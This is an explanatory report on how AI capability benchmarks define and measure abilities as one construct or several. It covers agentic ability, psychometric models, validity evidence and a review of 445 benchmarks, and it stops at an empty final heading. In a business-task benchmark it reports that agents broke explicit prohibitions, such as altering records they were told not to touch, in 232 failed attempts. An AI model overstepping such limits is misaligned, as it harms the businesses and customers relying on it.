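# One ability or many: composite and unified constructs in AI capability measurement, and the case of agentic ability

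## What does it mean to measure an ability as one thing or as several?

A benchmark is a set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. AI researchers use benchmarks to compare large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Companies and governments treat the scores as evidence of abilities such as reasoning, writing software or carrying out an errand for someone. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so whoever builds a benchmark has to decide what the ability being tested consists of, and in particular whether to treat it as one thing or as several that a model may have to different degrees. That choice affects which problems belong in the test, whether it makes sense to add up the scores, and what evidence would show that the test works.

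The choice is especially awkward for agentic ability, which is roughly the ability to pursue a goal over many steps by acting in an environment. Researchers disagree about its exact definition. They usually describe it as several abilities, such as planning, tool use, memory and recovery from error, but often report it as a single number.

### From an ability to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, separates four elements: a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. Its example is GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. The claim is what people conclude from the result, such as that a high-scoring model reasons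 well about mathematics.

A claim about an ability can easily go beyond what the task tests. The AIME, an American school competition, bans calculators, and its problems use numbers that candidates can manage by hand. As Bean and colleagues point out, a model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize claims of "general reasoning" that rest on narrow tests such as graduate-level exam questions.

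Problems can also start earlier, with how the phenomenon is defined. According to Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, benchmark builders often turn a loose idea into test questions without first writing down an explicit definition. *Position* compares MATH, whose builders had problem-solving in mind, with FrontierMath, whose builders were thinking of what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on MATH and badly on FrontierMath without either benchmark being flawed.

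Whether to measure an ability as one thing or as several is more than a technical matter, because people mostly care about more than benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because that determines whether it can file a tax return or price an insurance policy.

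Psychologists faced the same difficulty earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A construct is the abstract property that a test is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defined it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance"; this report applies the definition to AI systems. An indicator is an observed score that researchers relate to a construct in one of two ways. In a reflective model, the construct causes the scores, so researchers take them as evidence about it. In a formative model, the scores make up the construct.

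A unified construct is an ability that benchmark builders treat as a single trait, with no parts that need separate measurement. A composite construct is one that they define as a combination of sub-abilities, and a score for one of these is a sub-score. Bean and colleagues use navigating a two-dimensional map as an example of an ability that a benchmark can test alone. Their composite example is "agentic capabilities", which in one benchmark require recognising the user's intent, alignment, and producing output in a set structure. These labels describe how people choose to measure an ability. Navigating a map presumably also takes some memory and planning, and a builder who calls it unified is assuming that little is lost by leaving those unmeasured.

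### An agent with a refund to make

A language model only produces text, so in an agentic benchmark it needs a scaffold, which is software that turns its text into actions and returns the results. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which collects results from 30 agent benchmarks, defines an agent as a model paired with a scaffold. The agent acts in an environment, such as a shop's order database, and one or more verifiers (usually small programs, sometimes another language model) check what it did.

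An agent includes a scaffold as well as a model, so a score on an agentic test measures the two together, and a claim about the model alone needs further argument. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on the same 570 cases, each model once in a scaffold associated with its own family and once in a shared one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did 4.4 percentage points better in its own family's scaffold than in the shared one, while GLM-5.2 did 6.8 points worse. For the other three models, the difference was too uncertain to tell which scaffold was better.

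Suppose a customer tells an online shop's agent that one item in her order arrived broken and asks for her money back. The agent must understand that the request concerns one item, not the whole order. It must find the shop's refund policy and check whether it covers this case. It must call the right tool, which is the function in the shop's software that issues refunds, with the right order number and amount. It must keep track of what it has done so that it doesn't refund her twice. And it must stop once the refund has gone through and the customer knows.

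Agents go wrong at all of these points. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes an agent that misunderstood a customer who wanted two refunds sent to unusual payment methods or, failing that, to the original ones. The agent acted on the first preference and dropped the fallback. Lin and colleagues discuss an agent that refunds a duplicate charge after looking up a different charge for the same amount. The refund may be correct, but only by luck. In a run reproduced in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), an agent put a $15.50 purchase through twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed inspection, and only a check on the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155, caught the mistake.

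Suppose the shop tries its agent on 100 refunds and 40 go wrong. The 40% failure rate is a measurement of the whole task, and a benchmark that scores only whether the agent completed the whole task is called an end-to-end benchmark. Someone could also compare the agent's sub-abilities and find that it calls tools well but loses track of what it has done. This requires examining the attempts step by step or testing the parts separately, because a count of finished refunds doesn't show which sub-ability is weak. The shop's manager needs the failure rate to decide whether the agent may handle refunds unsupervised, but it is of little use to the engineer who has to improve the agent. Knowing that the agent loses track helps the engineer much more, since the remedy might be as simple as a running log, and more practice at calling tools would be wasted effort.

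*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of retail and airline service agents, measures ability both as one thing, through a success rate, and as several, through a breakdown of failures. It scored each attempt mainly by whether the database ended in the correct state. In one run of 115 retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded on 65.2%. Yao, Shinn and colleagues then read through the 40 failures. Four came from mistakes in the test itself. Of the other 36, about 55% involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, 25% a wrong decision about what the rules allowed, and 19% a request that the agent only partly carried out. GPT-4o and these percentages are long out of date, but the breakdown still shows differences between failures that a success rate leaves out.

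Lin and colleagues offer a more recent case. On tasks that called for exactly one action with real consequences, their ten combinations of model and scaffold succeeded between 31% and 61% of the time. Most of the weakness came from agents acting too early or stopping their investigation too soon, rather than from calling tools badly. When an agent acted after collecting all the evidence it needed, it succeeded 93% to 100% of the time in nine of the ten combinations, and 83% in the tenth. However, agents probably collect all the evidence more often on easier cases, which would make their tool-calling look better than it is.

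An agent may also never reach the step a researcher wants to study. In tests of security agents, *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed weak at reusing earlier results largely because of runs in which it had not yet produced anything to reuse.

### What makes a score believable

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. Meehl and R. C. Challman first formulated the idea while serving on a committee of the American Psychological Association, and Cronbach and Meehl gave it its classic statement in 1955. The idea was meant for tests that can't be checked against a definite outcome. An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know who will work well, so he can check whether the scores predict good work. A psychologist who wants to measure proneness to anxiety has no comparable outcome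 to check.

Cronbach and Meehl proposed collecting many pieces of indirect evidence and asking which construct explains them best. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If its scores also correlate at .68 with an existing anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety explains the results much better than ambition does.

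Later writers distinguish several kinds of evidence, of which four matter here.

- **Content validity** is the degree to which a test covers the whole construct and not, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) puts it, "only an easily measurable subset". A refund benchmark in which every customer deserves a refund would lack it, because the agent would never have to refuse.
- **Convergent validity** means that scores for the same construct agree, so that two refund benchmarks built by different teams should rank agents in roughly the same order.
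- **Discriminant validity** means that scores for different constructs agree less, so that a test of memory should not simply reproduce the ranking from a test of tool use.
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which a score forecasts something outside the test, such as the share of refunds that go wrong once the shop puts the agent to work.

Discriminant validity is the least intuitive of these, because agreement between tests usually seems like a good sign. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) argues that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else. Its classic example is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness at .29 to .48, so the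 results gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

The same thing happens with AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models rank on 56 benchmarks. An accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The same check applies to separate sub-scores for planning, memory and tool use. If all three rank agents identically, together they give about as much information on how the agents compare as any one of them does.

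### Reasons for one number and reasons for a profile

Critics sometimes underrate the case for a single number. A buyer choosing among sixteen agents cannot rank them without some overall measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks to place models on one scale. Forecasting also needs a single series. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they take people. Krsteski and colleagues report that METR found this length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A single trend is easy to state and to check against later models, whereas six sub-scores would give six trends.

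Rules raise a similar need. If a regulator wants extra safeguards for agents above a certain level of ability, or a shop lets an agent pay refunds only if it succeeds at least 95% of the time, someone must be able to determine whether an agent meets the threshold. A profile can also be used for this, but only after someone has set a threshold for each part or decided how to combine the parts.

An overall score is also statistically more stable than the scores for its parts. Banerjee and colleagues tested sixteen systems on 555 business tasks, only 18 of which concerned sales. One changed result moves a sales score by more than five percentage points and the overall score by less than a fifth of a point. Their leading system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed exactly 480 tasks in each of two repeat runs, even though 30 individual results differed between the runs.

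However, people who want to use an agent for a particular purpose usually need the detailed scores. They may need them to diagnose a problem, as the engineer did, or to choose an agent that suits their purpose. In the same tests, the two lowest-scoring systems tied at 64.32% overall, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano succeeded on 81% of retail tasks and 32% of customer-support tasks, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning succeeded on 74% and 42%. The system that did best on customer support ranked only twelfth overall. These scores are for kinds of business, not sub-abilities, so a shop could use them to choose an agent but not to find out what GPT-4.1 Nano is missing when it deals with customer support.

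Risk assessment may be the strongest reason, because failures that lower a success rate equally can differ greatly in the harm they cause. An unfinished refund is a nuisance for the shop, but money paid out on someone else's account is a loss and perhaps a legal problem. Some of the 555 tasks came with explicit prohibitions, such as records that the agent must not alter. Across all sixteen systems, 876 attempts at those tasks failed. The agent broke a prohibition in 232 of them, and in the other 644 it only got some other required part of the job wrong.

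To use a profile, though, somebody has to decide what the parts are, and the same failure can be classified in different ways. If an agent forgets the second half of a customer's request, it has lost track of what it was doing, according to the list of refund steps above. Yao and colleagues would classify the failure as a partly completed request, and in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues it would probably show up as a missing action. An engineer might well try to fix a different thing depending on which description they started from.

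## Does an ability cause the scores, or do the scores make up the ability?

An engineer might test AI agents that handle refunds separately on understanding requests, using tools, keeping track of what they have done, and recovering from mistakes. Suppose one agent beats another on all four tests. Perhaps it has more of an underlying ability that helps with all four. Or perhaps "agentic ability" is only a name for doing well at these four things, in which case the agent has more of it by definition. Measurement theorists write the two possibilities as equations, which have different implications for what the scores should look like and which tests the engineer can leave out.

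### Two equations

In the reflective model, the construct causes the scores:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the score on indicator i, so x₁ might be an agent's score on the tool-use test and x₂ its score on the memory test. The construct is η (eta), and the loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit. The term εᵢ (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score, including luck and whatever is peculiar to that test. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of employees' sense of autonomy, which researchers measure by asking how strongly they agree with statements such as "Making my own decisions". Somebody who comes to feel freer at work should agree more strongly with all the statements.

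In the formative model, causation runs from the scores to the construct:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ, or for short η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

The coefficient γᵢ (gamma) is the contribution of indicator i to the construct. The disturbance ζ (zeta) is the part of the construct that the listed indicators leave out. A standard example is socioeconomic status, which sociologists build from income, education and occupation. Edwards quotes a textbook that says people have high status because they are wealthy or well educated, not the other way around.

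The two equations treat error differently. In the reflective model, each score has its own error term, ε, so one test can be noisy without making the others noisy. The formative model has no error terms for individual scores. Its ζ represents causes missing from the list, not errors in measuring the listed causes.

Some indices have no ζ. Midwives and doctors give a newborn an Apgar score by marking heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each and adding up the marks. The Apgar score is defined as this total, so the total can't leave any of it out. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, call the ingredients of such a sum composite indicators. The coefficients of composite indicators are weights that somebody chose, and the indicators need not have anything in common. They distinguish these from causal indicators, which belong to one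 concept and affect it. Divorce, a new job and a house move are causal indicators of exposure to stress, so the coefficient for divorce is an estimate of how much a divorce adds to that exposure. Writers often call both kinds "formative", which has caused much confusion.

Psychologists used the reflective model for most of the twentieth century, usually without stating it as an assumption. Bollen and Bauldry trace the habit to Charles Spearman, who in 1904 treated intelligence as the cause of people's test scores. They say that the sociologist H. M. Blalock was apparently the first to describe the alternative, in 1964, and that awareness of it grew quickly after a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* reports that intelligence researchers have still mostly not adopted the alternative, and argues that they should test the reflective assumption.

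### What the scores should look like

In the reflective equation, η is the only thing the scores share if the errors are independent of η and of one another. When η and every score are also scaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, λᵢλⱼ. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, give a correlation of 0.72. If the loadings are all positive, all the scores must correlate positively, and better indicators, which have higher loadings, correlate more strongly.

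Four scores allow a stricter check. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first score and the second, then r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should all be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three are 0.30. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use such equalities to tell the two kinds of indicator apart. But Edwards warns that scores that make up a construct can coincidentally show the pattern expected of reflective ones.

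The formative equation describes how the scores produce η but not what produces the scores, so the correlations between scores can be positive, negative or zero, as Muñoz (2025) notes in *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires*. Memory and tool use could be unrelated across agents and still both belong to agentic ability. High correlations in fact make it harder to estimate what each score contributes by itself.

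The models also differ in what happens when somebody drops a test. Reflective indicators are interchangeable because they all measure the same thing, so losing one reduces precision somewhat but doesn't change what the construct means. Edwards cites Bollen and Lennox for the view that removing a formative indicator removes part of the construct. If the engineer drops the test of recovery from error, the remaining score measures how well an agent does when nothing goes wrong.

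Internal consistency, the degree to which a set of scores correlate with one another, is where the difference matters most in practice. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardized scores with an average correlation of r,

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With four scores, an average correlation of 0.7 gives 2.8 / 3.1, or 0.90, and an average correlation of 0.1 gives 0.4 / 1.3, or 0.31.

Suppose the four scores come from four tests of memory, so the construct should be reflective, with memory causing the scores. With equal loadings, a correlation of 0.7 between tests means that memory accounts for 70% of the variation in each score, and dropping one test would lower alpha only from 0.90 to 0.88. A correlation of 0.1 means that memory accounts for just 10%. Alpha is then 0.31, which is too low for tests of a single ability, and the engineer should write better ones. But if the four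 scores stand for different sub-abilities that together make up agentic ability, an alpha of 0.31 is not a problem, because the engineer had no reason to expect the scores to agree.

*Knowledge, risk perception and household practices related to indoor chemical pollution*, a survey of households in the United Arab Emirates, reports an alpha of 0.63 for the questions about knowledge and 0.65 for those about attitudes, but only 0.26 for an index of safe practices. The researchers kept the index because it deliberately combined behaviours that can't substitute for one another, but they advised caution in interpreting it and reported the protective and polluting behaviours separately. An analyst who applied the usual rules might have cut items until the rest correlated more strongly. *The validity of the diabetes self-management questionnaire (DSMQ) in Hungarian patients* warns that routine use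 of alpha on an index can lead researchers to discard suitable items this way.

We can't use alpha to decide which model is right, though. Edwards complains that some researchers who find a low alpha conclude that their measure must have been formative, when they may have written bad questions. A high alpha is also weak evidence, because alpha rises with the number of items. A benchmark of 500 questions that correlate with each other at only 0.05 has an alpha of 0.96.

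Desai and colleagues similarly treat disagreement among an AI benchmark's questions as a reason to examine the benchmark more closely, not as proof that it is invalid. Part of their analysis uses a statistical model that assumes a single trait explains a system's answers to every question. They expect that assumption to fail for some of their 56 benchmarks.

### Parts that share a cause

A composite construct has several parts by definition, but this does not make it formative, because the parts may have a common cause. Suppose that planning and memory are distinct sub-abilities and that some general ability improves both. The engineer could describe this with a hierarchical model, which has two layers of reflective equations:

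ξⱼ = βⱼη + uⱼ

xᵢ = λᵢξⱼ + εᵢ

Here ξⱼ (xi) is a sub-ability, βⱼ (beta) is its loading on the general ability η, and uⱼ is the part specific to that sub-ability. In this model, both the sub-abilities and the general ability are real. If planning has a loading of 0.8 on the general ability, memory has a loading of 0.7, and each test has a loading of 0.9 on its own sub-ability, then two planning tests correlate at 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A planning test and a memory test correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.45.

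A bifactor model connects the general ability to each test directly:

xᵢ = λᵢg + κᵢsⱼ + εᵢ

The general factor g affects all the tests. The group factor sⱼ, which is independent of g, affects only the tests of one sub-ability, with loading κᵢ (kappa). If every test has a general loading of 0.6 and a group loading of 0.5, two planning tests correlate at 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, while a planning test and a memory test correlate at 0.36. The bifactor model is more flexible than the hierarchical one because it allows one planning test to depend mostly on general ability and another mostly on something specific to planning. In a hierarchical model, general ability affects planning tests only through planning ability, so every planning test depends on the general and planning-specific parts in the same proportion.

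A mere bundle has no general cause. Its parts may still correlate, but their membership in the bundle doesn't explain why. The difference matters to engineers because if a general ability lies behind planning and memory, raising it will improve both, whereas in a bundle each part may need separate work. Alpha is again a poor guide. Two planning tests and two memory tests with the correlations in the hierarchical example have an alpha of 0.84, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a single undivided trait.

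Researchers can compare these structures with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which scores depend on which factors, then check whether the data contradict each proposed structure. *AI Cartography* (2026) does this for collections of AI benchmarks and includes a bifactor model among the candidates. It contrasts the method with principal component analysis, which is commonly used to condense many scores into a few weighted sums. Principal component analysis doesn't test any hypothesis about what produced the scores, so Edwards groups principal components with the formative model.

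A construct can also be reflective at one level and formative at another. For example, several memory tests may reflect an agent's memory, while memory, planning and tool use together make up its agentic ability. Muñoz calls such mixtures higher-order models. The model in this example is probably closest to what people mean when they list the parts of agentic ability, although such a list doesn't show whether the parts have a common cause.

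### Whether a formative construct exists

Psychologists and methodologists have argued for decades about whether a formative construct is anything more than its definition. According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and variations in that attribute cause variations in the scores. A reflective measure can meet both conditions, but a purely formative index can't, because its construct is formed from the scores and so cannot cause them. By this standard, the Apgar score doesn't measure an attribute, though it may still be useful to doctors.

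*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), an earlier paper by the same three authors, argues that reflective models make sense only to someone who believes that the construct is real. But it adds that most such models compare individuals at one point in time, so at best they explain differences between people. Suppose that 70% of people at a certain level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them might have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% might be certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. The model cannot distinguish these cases. By the same reasoning, a factor found by comparing fifty language models describes how the models differ, and need not correspond to any component inside one of them.

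Edwards concludes that researchers should abandon formative models. He argues first that their total scores are ambiguous. A manager asked to rate an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness with one number would rightly object, and adding up three separate ratings produces an equally ambiguous number. Edwards also disputes the claim that the components cause the construct, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. If income is part of socioeconomic status, it can't cause that status, just as a wheel can't cause the car it is part of.

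His most technical objection is that nobody can estimate a formative model from its indicators alone, because many different sets of coefficients fit equally well. Researchers have to add at least two outcomes of the construct. For example, Bollen and Bauldry use an American survey from 1991 to model how healthy people believe they are. They treat a visit to the doctor and time in hospital as causes of this belief, and people's rating of their own health and satisfaction with it as effects. But choosing different outcomes changes the coefficients, and with them the meaning of the construct. The mix of sub-abilities that best predicts success with refunds would presumably differ from the mix that best predicts success in writing software, so an engineer who estimated both would have two different constructs under the same name.

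In *In defense of causal-formative indicators* (2017), Bollen and Diamantopoulos answer seven common criticisms. They say that critics often confuse causal indicators with composite ones, or treat a problem that affects all indicators as if it were unique to causal ones. Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, finds several of their points convincing, including that reflective constructs can also change meaning when the rest of the model changes, but he still wants more theory. Bollen and Diamantopoulos seem to be in the minority. *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* lists them as exceptions and cites ten works on the other side.

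The distinction between causal and composite indicators does answer part of Edwards's case. A divorce can cause stress because it is not a part of stress. Edwards would reply that the cause is the divorce itself, not the questionnaire answer that records it, since that answer may be wrong. His remedy therefore replaces each formative score with a construct that has several reflective measures, and these constructs, instead of the scores, determine the general one. For agents this would mean several tests of memory, several of planning and so on, plus at least two direct measures of overall performance. It would also allow for error in the sub-scores, which the ordinary formative model ignores. If researchers accept this arrangement, the two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

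Where a construct is nothing but a combination of parts, Edwards would drop it and analyse the parts together. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls the formative approach "measurement by fiat", meaning that an authority decrees which criteria constitute the construct, and gives professional accreditation as an example. Fiat seems harmless there, because nobody wonders whether accreditation exists apart from its requirements. A shop could likewise decree that an agent is fit to handle refunds if it passes four tests, as long as the shop did not present the decree as a discovery about agents.

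### One number and a more complicated reality

VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, thinks both models are wrong, mainly for an empirical reason. If a single quantity η carries all of a construct's influence, then every indicator should be related to later outcomes, and in a reflective model the strength of each relation should match the indicator's loading. Researchers can check this but rarely do.

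One of his examples is social integration. A study of 76,362 American nurses added up scores for attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. Over roughly two decades from 1992, the most integrated quarter of the nurses developed coronary heart disease at a rate 21% lower than the least integrated quarter. But when the researchers examined the indicators separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, and the other three showed almost no association. VanderWeele acknowledges that other differences between the women may explain part of this. Even so, the results fit poorly with the idea that social integration is a single quantity.

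He finds the same in a scale that most people would call reflective. The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks how far people agree with five statements. Four are associated with mortality, but there is practically no evidence of an association for the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing".

A set of scores can fit a one-factor model very well and still behave like this, because the fit depends only on how the scores correlate with one another, not on whether the factor affects anything. VanderWeele argues that defenders of the formative model are right that researchers always construct the measure out of indicators. In his view, defenders of the reflective model are also right that something in the world produced those indicators, but wrong to suppose that it is a single quantity. He therefore agrees with Borsboom and colleagues that the scores have a real cause,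 but thinks this cause nearly always has several dimensions.

VanderWeele also doubts that constructs come in two natural kinds. Researchers can measure the same construct, life satisfaction, with a set of similar questions about life in general or with separate questions about work, family, health and money, which give something like an index. He accepts a single number as an outcome if the people who use it value its parts equally. But he wants researchers to define the construct before they choose the items, and to examine each item's relation to outcomes separately. The engineer would therefore check whether tool use, memory and the rest each predict failed refunds before attributing the failures to low agentic ability.

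### The two models applied to AI

The most explicit use of this theory in AI evaluation is *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025, revised 2026). It sets out both equations and adopts the two conditions for validity from Borsboom and colleagues, but it does not sort existing AI benchmarks into reflective and formative ones. Its main argument concerns reflective tests, such as personality questionnaires, whose designers estimated the loadings from human answers. A language model's score on such a test means the same as a person's only if the loadings are the same for both.

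Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. One item, which is meant to reflect open-mindedness, asks whether the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. The experiment is only suggestive, because it treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. GPT-4 also gave the same answer every time to 18 of the items, so these were excluded, and the analysis uses principal components, which are a weak basis for conclusions about causes. Still, it shows how a questionnaire can produce a normal-looking score when the assumed relationship between traits and answers doesn't hold.

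MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a plain average over all questions counts law almost six times as heavily. Sühr and colleagues call it absurd to claim that extra training on legal questions would raise a model's general intelligence. The two equations help explain why. If general intelligence causes the scores, training aimed at legal questions changes something specific to the law score and leaves η unchanged. If the average defines the construct, the same training does improve it, because law is one of its parts. A developer may report the average as an index of performance on these subjects, but calling it a measure of intelligence is a causal claim that needs other evidence.

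People usually offer correlations between benchmarks as evidence of an underlying ability. Kearns notes that these correlations are weak evidence without discriminant validity; for example, MATH should correlate better with FrontierMath than with geography trivia. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose inventors argue that it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. The agreement may be real, but its cause might be the amount of computing power used to train each model, which may not amount to intelligence.

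In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone argue that no evidence about a construct matters more than its causal relation to its indicators, and that finding this relation requires experimental manipulation. This is difficult with people, because an experimenter can't simply adjust their intelligence or social class, but it is easier with AI models. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can change a model's training data, parameters or context, and then retest it with no memory of earlier attempts.

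The engineer could use this freedom to test for a common cause by comparing two changes, such as more training and more time to reason. VanderWeele's reasoning suggests that if both changes work by raising a single η, they should improve the four scores in the same proportions. If one change mainly helped memory and the other mainly helped planning, a single ability could not account for both results. Switching to a larger model and seeing all four scores rise would not be enough, because the larger model might be better at four separate things.

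## How do benchmark authors handle the choice?

Bean and colleagues checked whether the descriptions of the abilities tested by 445 benchmarks have several parts, and whether each part gets a score. They found that most benchmark authors describe a composite construct. But it is often hard to tell from the description what the score includes, as three well-known benchmarks show.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

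Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened these, mostly to remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. To check the screening, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had wrongly dropped one of the nine papers that belonged in the review and wrongly kept two that did not.

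By the reviewers' count, 61.2% of the benchmarks defined the ability as a composite and 36.5% as a single whole. The authors gave some definition in 78.2% of the papers. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness", which people define in different ways.

One reviewer judged most of the papers, but two reviewers read each paper in a random sample of 46. They gave the same answer 68.1% of the time on average. Some of this agreement could come from guessing, so the team also calculated a kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than guessing and 1 when it is perfect:

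κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree, and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. But the reviewers agreed on only 58.5% of papers about whether the construct was composite, single or something else, so kappa for that question was (0.585 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.378. Even that may be too high, because the formula assumes that a guesser picks the three answers equally often. Two people who answered at random in the proportions of the final results would agree on about 51% of papers. The reviewers agreed on 53.7% of papers about whether the construct was defined at all, which gives a kappa of 0.073, barely better than chance.

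So composite definitions are probably common, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The disagreement also suggests that in many papers even a specialist can't be sure whether the authors mean one ability or several.

The reviewers also recorded whether authors who named several elements measured them separately. They answered yes for 261 benchmarks and no for 46, so separate measurement appears to be normal practice, although "separately" can mean different things. In 363 cases the authors reported scores for some subset of their tasks, but the subset might be the hardest questions, which would not isolate a sub-ability.

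Fewer papers give evidence that their scores behave as their definitions imply. Only 35.2% compared their results with those from another benchmark that measures something similar, which is the minimum for judging convergent validity. Kearns argues that scores with both convergent and discriminant validity help researchers explain what a model can do and predict how well it will do on related tasks.

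The review has some large gaps. It includes no papers published after 2024, so it misses the many agent benchmarks released since. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those in specialised journals or meetings. And because it records how authors describe their constructs, it can't show whether the abilities are actually separate in the way the authors describe.

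### What the reviewers recommend

Bean and colleagues presented the review at NeurIPS in 2025, with eight recommendations and a checklist. In one checklist item, they advise authors to identify any sub-components and measure each one separately, so that users can interpret the results more easily. They concede that combining several measures of the same concept in a benchmark can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

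This concession fits the reflective model, but it doesn't settle what to do when the parts are different abilities and somebody still needs a total.

Bean and colleagues also advise authors to test separately any ability that a benchmark requires but is not meant to measure. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a set format, such as the structured data that one program passes to another, and some models have trouble with the format itself. An agent might choose the right order and refund but write "20 dollars" where the shop's software accepts only "20.00". An end-to-end benchmark would count this as a failed refund, and a reader might conclude that the agent had misunderstood the refund policy. Bean and colleagues therefore also recommend letting models retry after a formatting error. Similarly, if a reasoning test requires facts about the world, authors should first check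 whether the model knows them.

Whether a skill is a nuisance or part of the construct depends on the definition, though. Bean and colleagues treat output format as a possible distortion in general, but they also list "structured output generation" among the sub-abilities of an agent. The formatting error is noise to someone who wants to know how well a model understands refund policies, but a weakness to the shop that has to connect the agent to its payment software.

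### Crossing a map

The review's example of a unified construct is crossing a two-dimensional map. It comes from *GameTraversalBenchmark* by Nasir, James and Togelius (2024), which has 150 game maps written as rows of characters. The model must list the moves that take it from one target square to the next by the shortest route. It earns 200 points for stopping on the target and fewer for stopping nearby, and it loses 100 for ending eight or more squares away. It also loses a point for every move and every mistake in its output, such as a command that doesn't exist. The benchmark then rescales the total to a maximum of 100.

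So the construct is unified, but Nasir and colleagues call the score composite because it combines closeness to the target, the length of the route and output errors. The first two measure how well the model found its way. The penalty for errors is meant to test how well the model controls its output, which is a different ability.

The 2024 results show how much this mixture can hide. Llama 3 70B landed exactly on the target 1.06% of the time and Gemma 7B 0.29%, but Gemma scored higher (15.7 against 11.4) because Llama took much longer routes. A program that made roughly the right number of moves, but chose them at random, scored 18.0 and beat six of the ten language models. Nasir and colleagues also published the score's components separately, so readers can see that a score of 18 required hardly any planning.

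They add that finding a path is only one dimension of planning. Pathfinding is therefore the whole construct in their benchmark but would be a sub-ability in a broader test of planning. It can also be divided further. In *MANGO* (2024), a benchmark based on text adventure games, the model reads a walkthrough of a game and then answers questions about either where a series of moves would lead or how to get from one place to another. A single navigation score would not reveal if a model could follow directions well but not work out a route.

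### Word problems in mathematics

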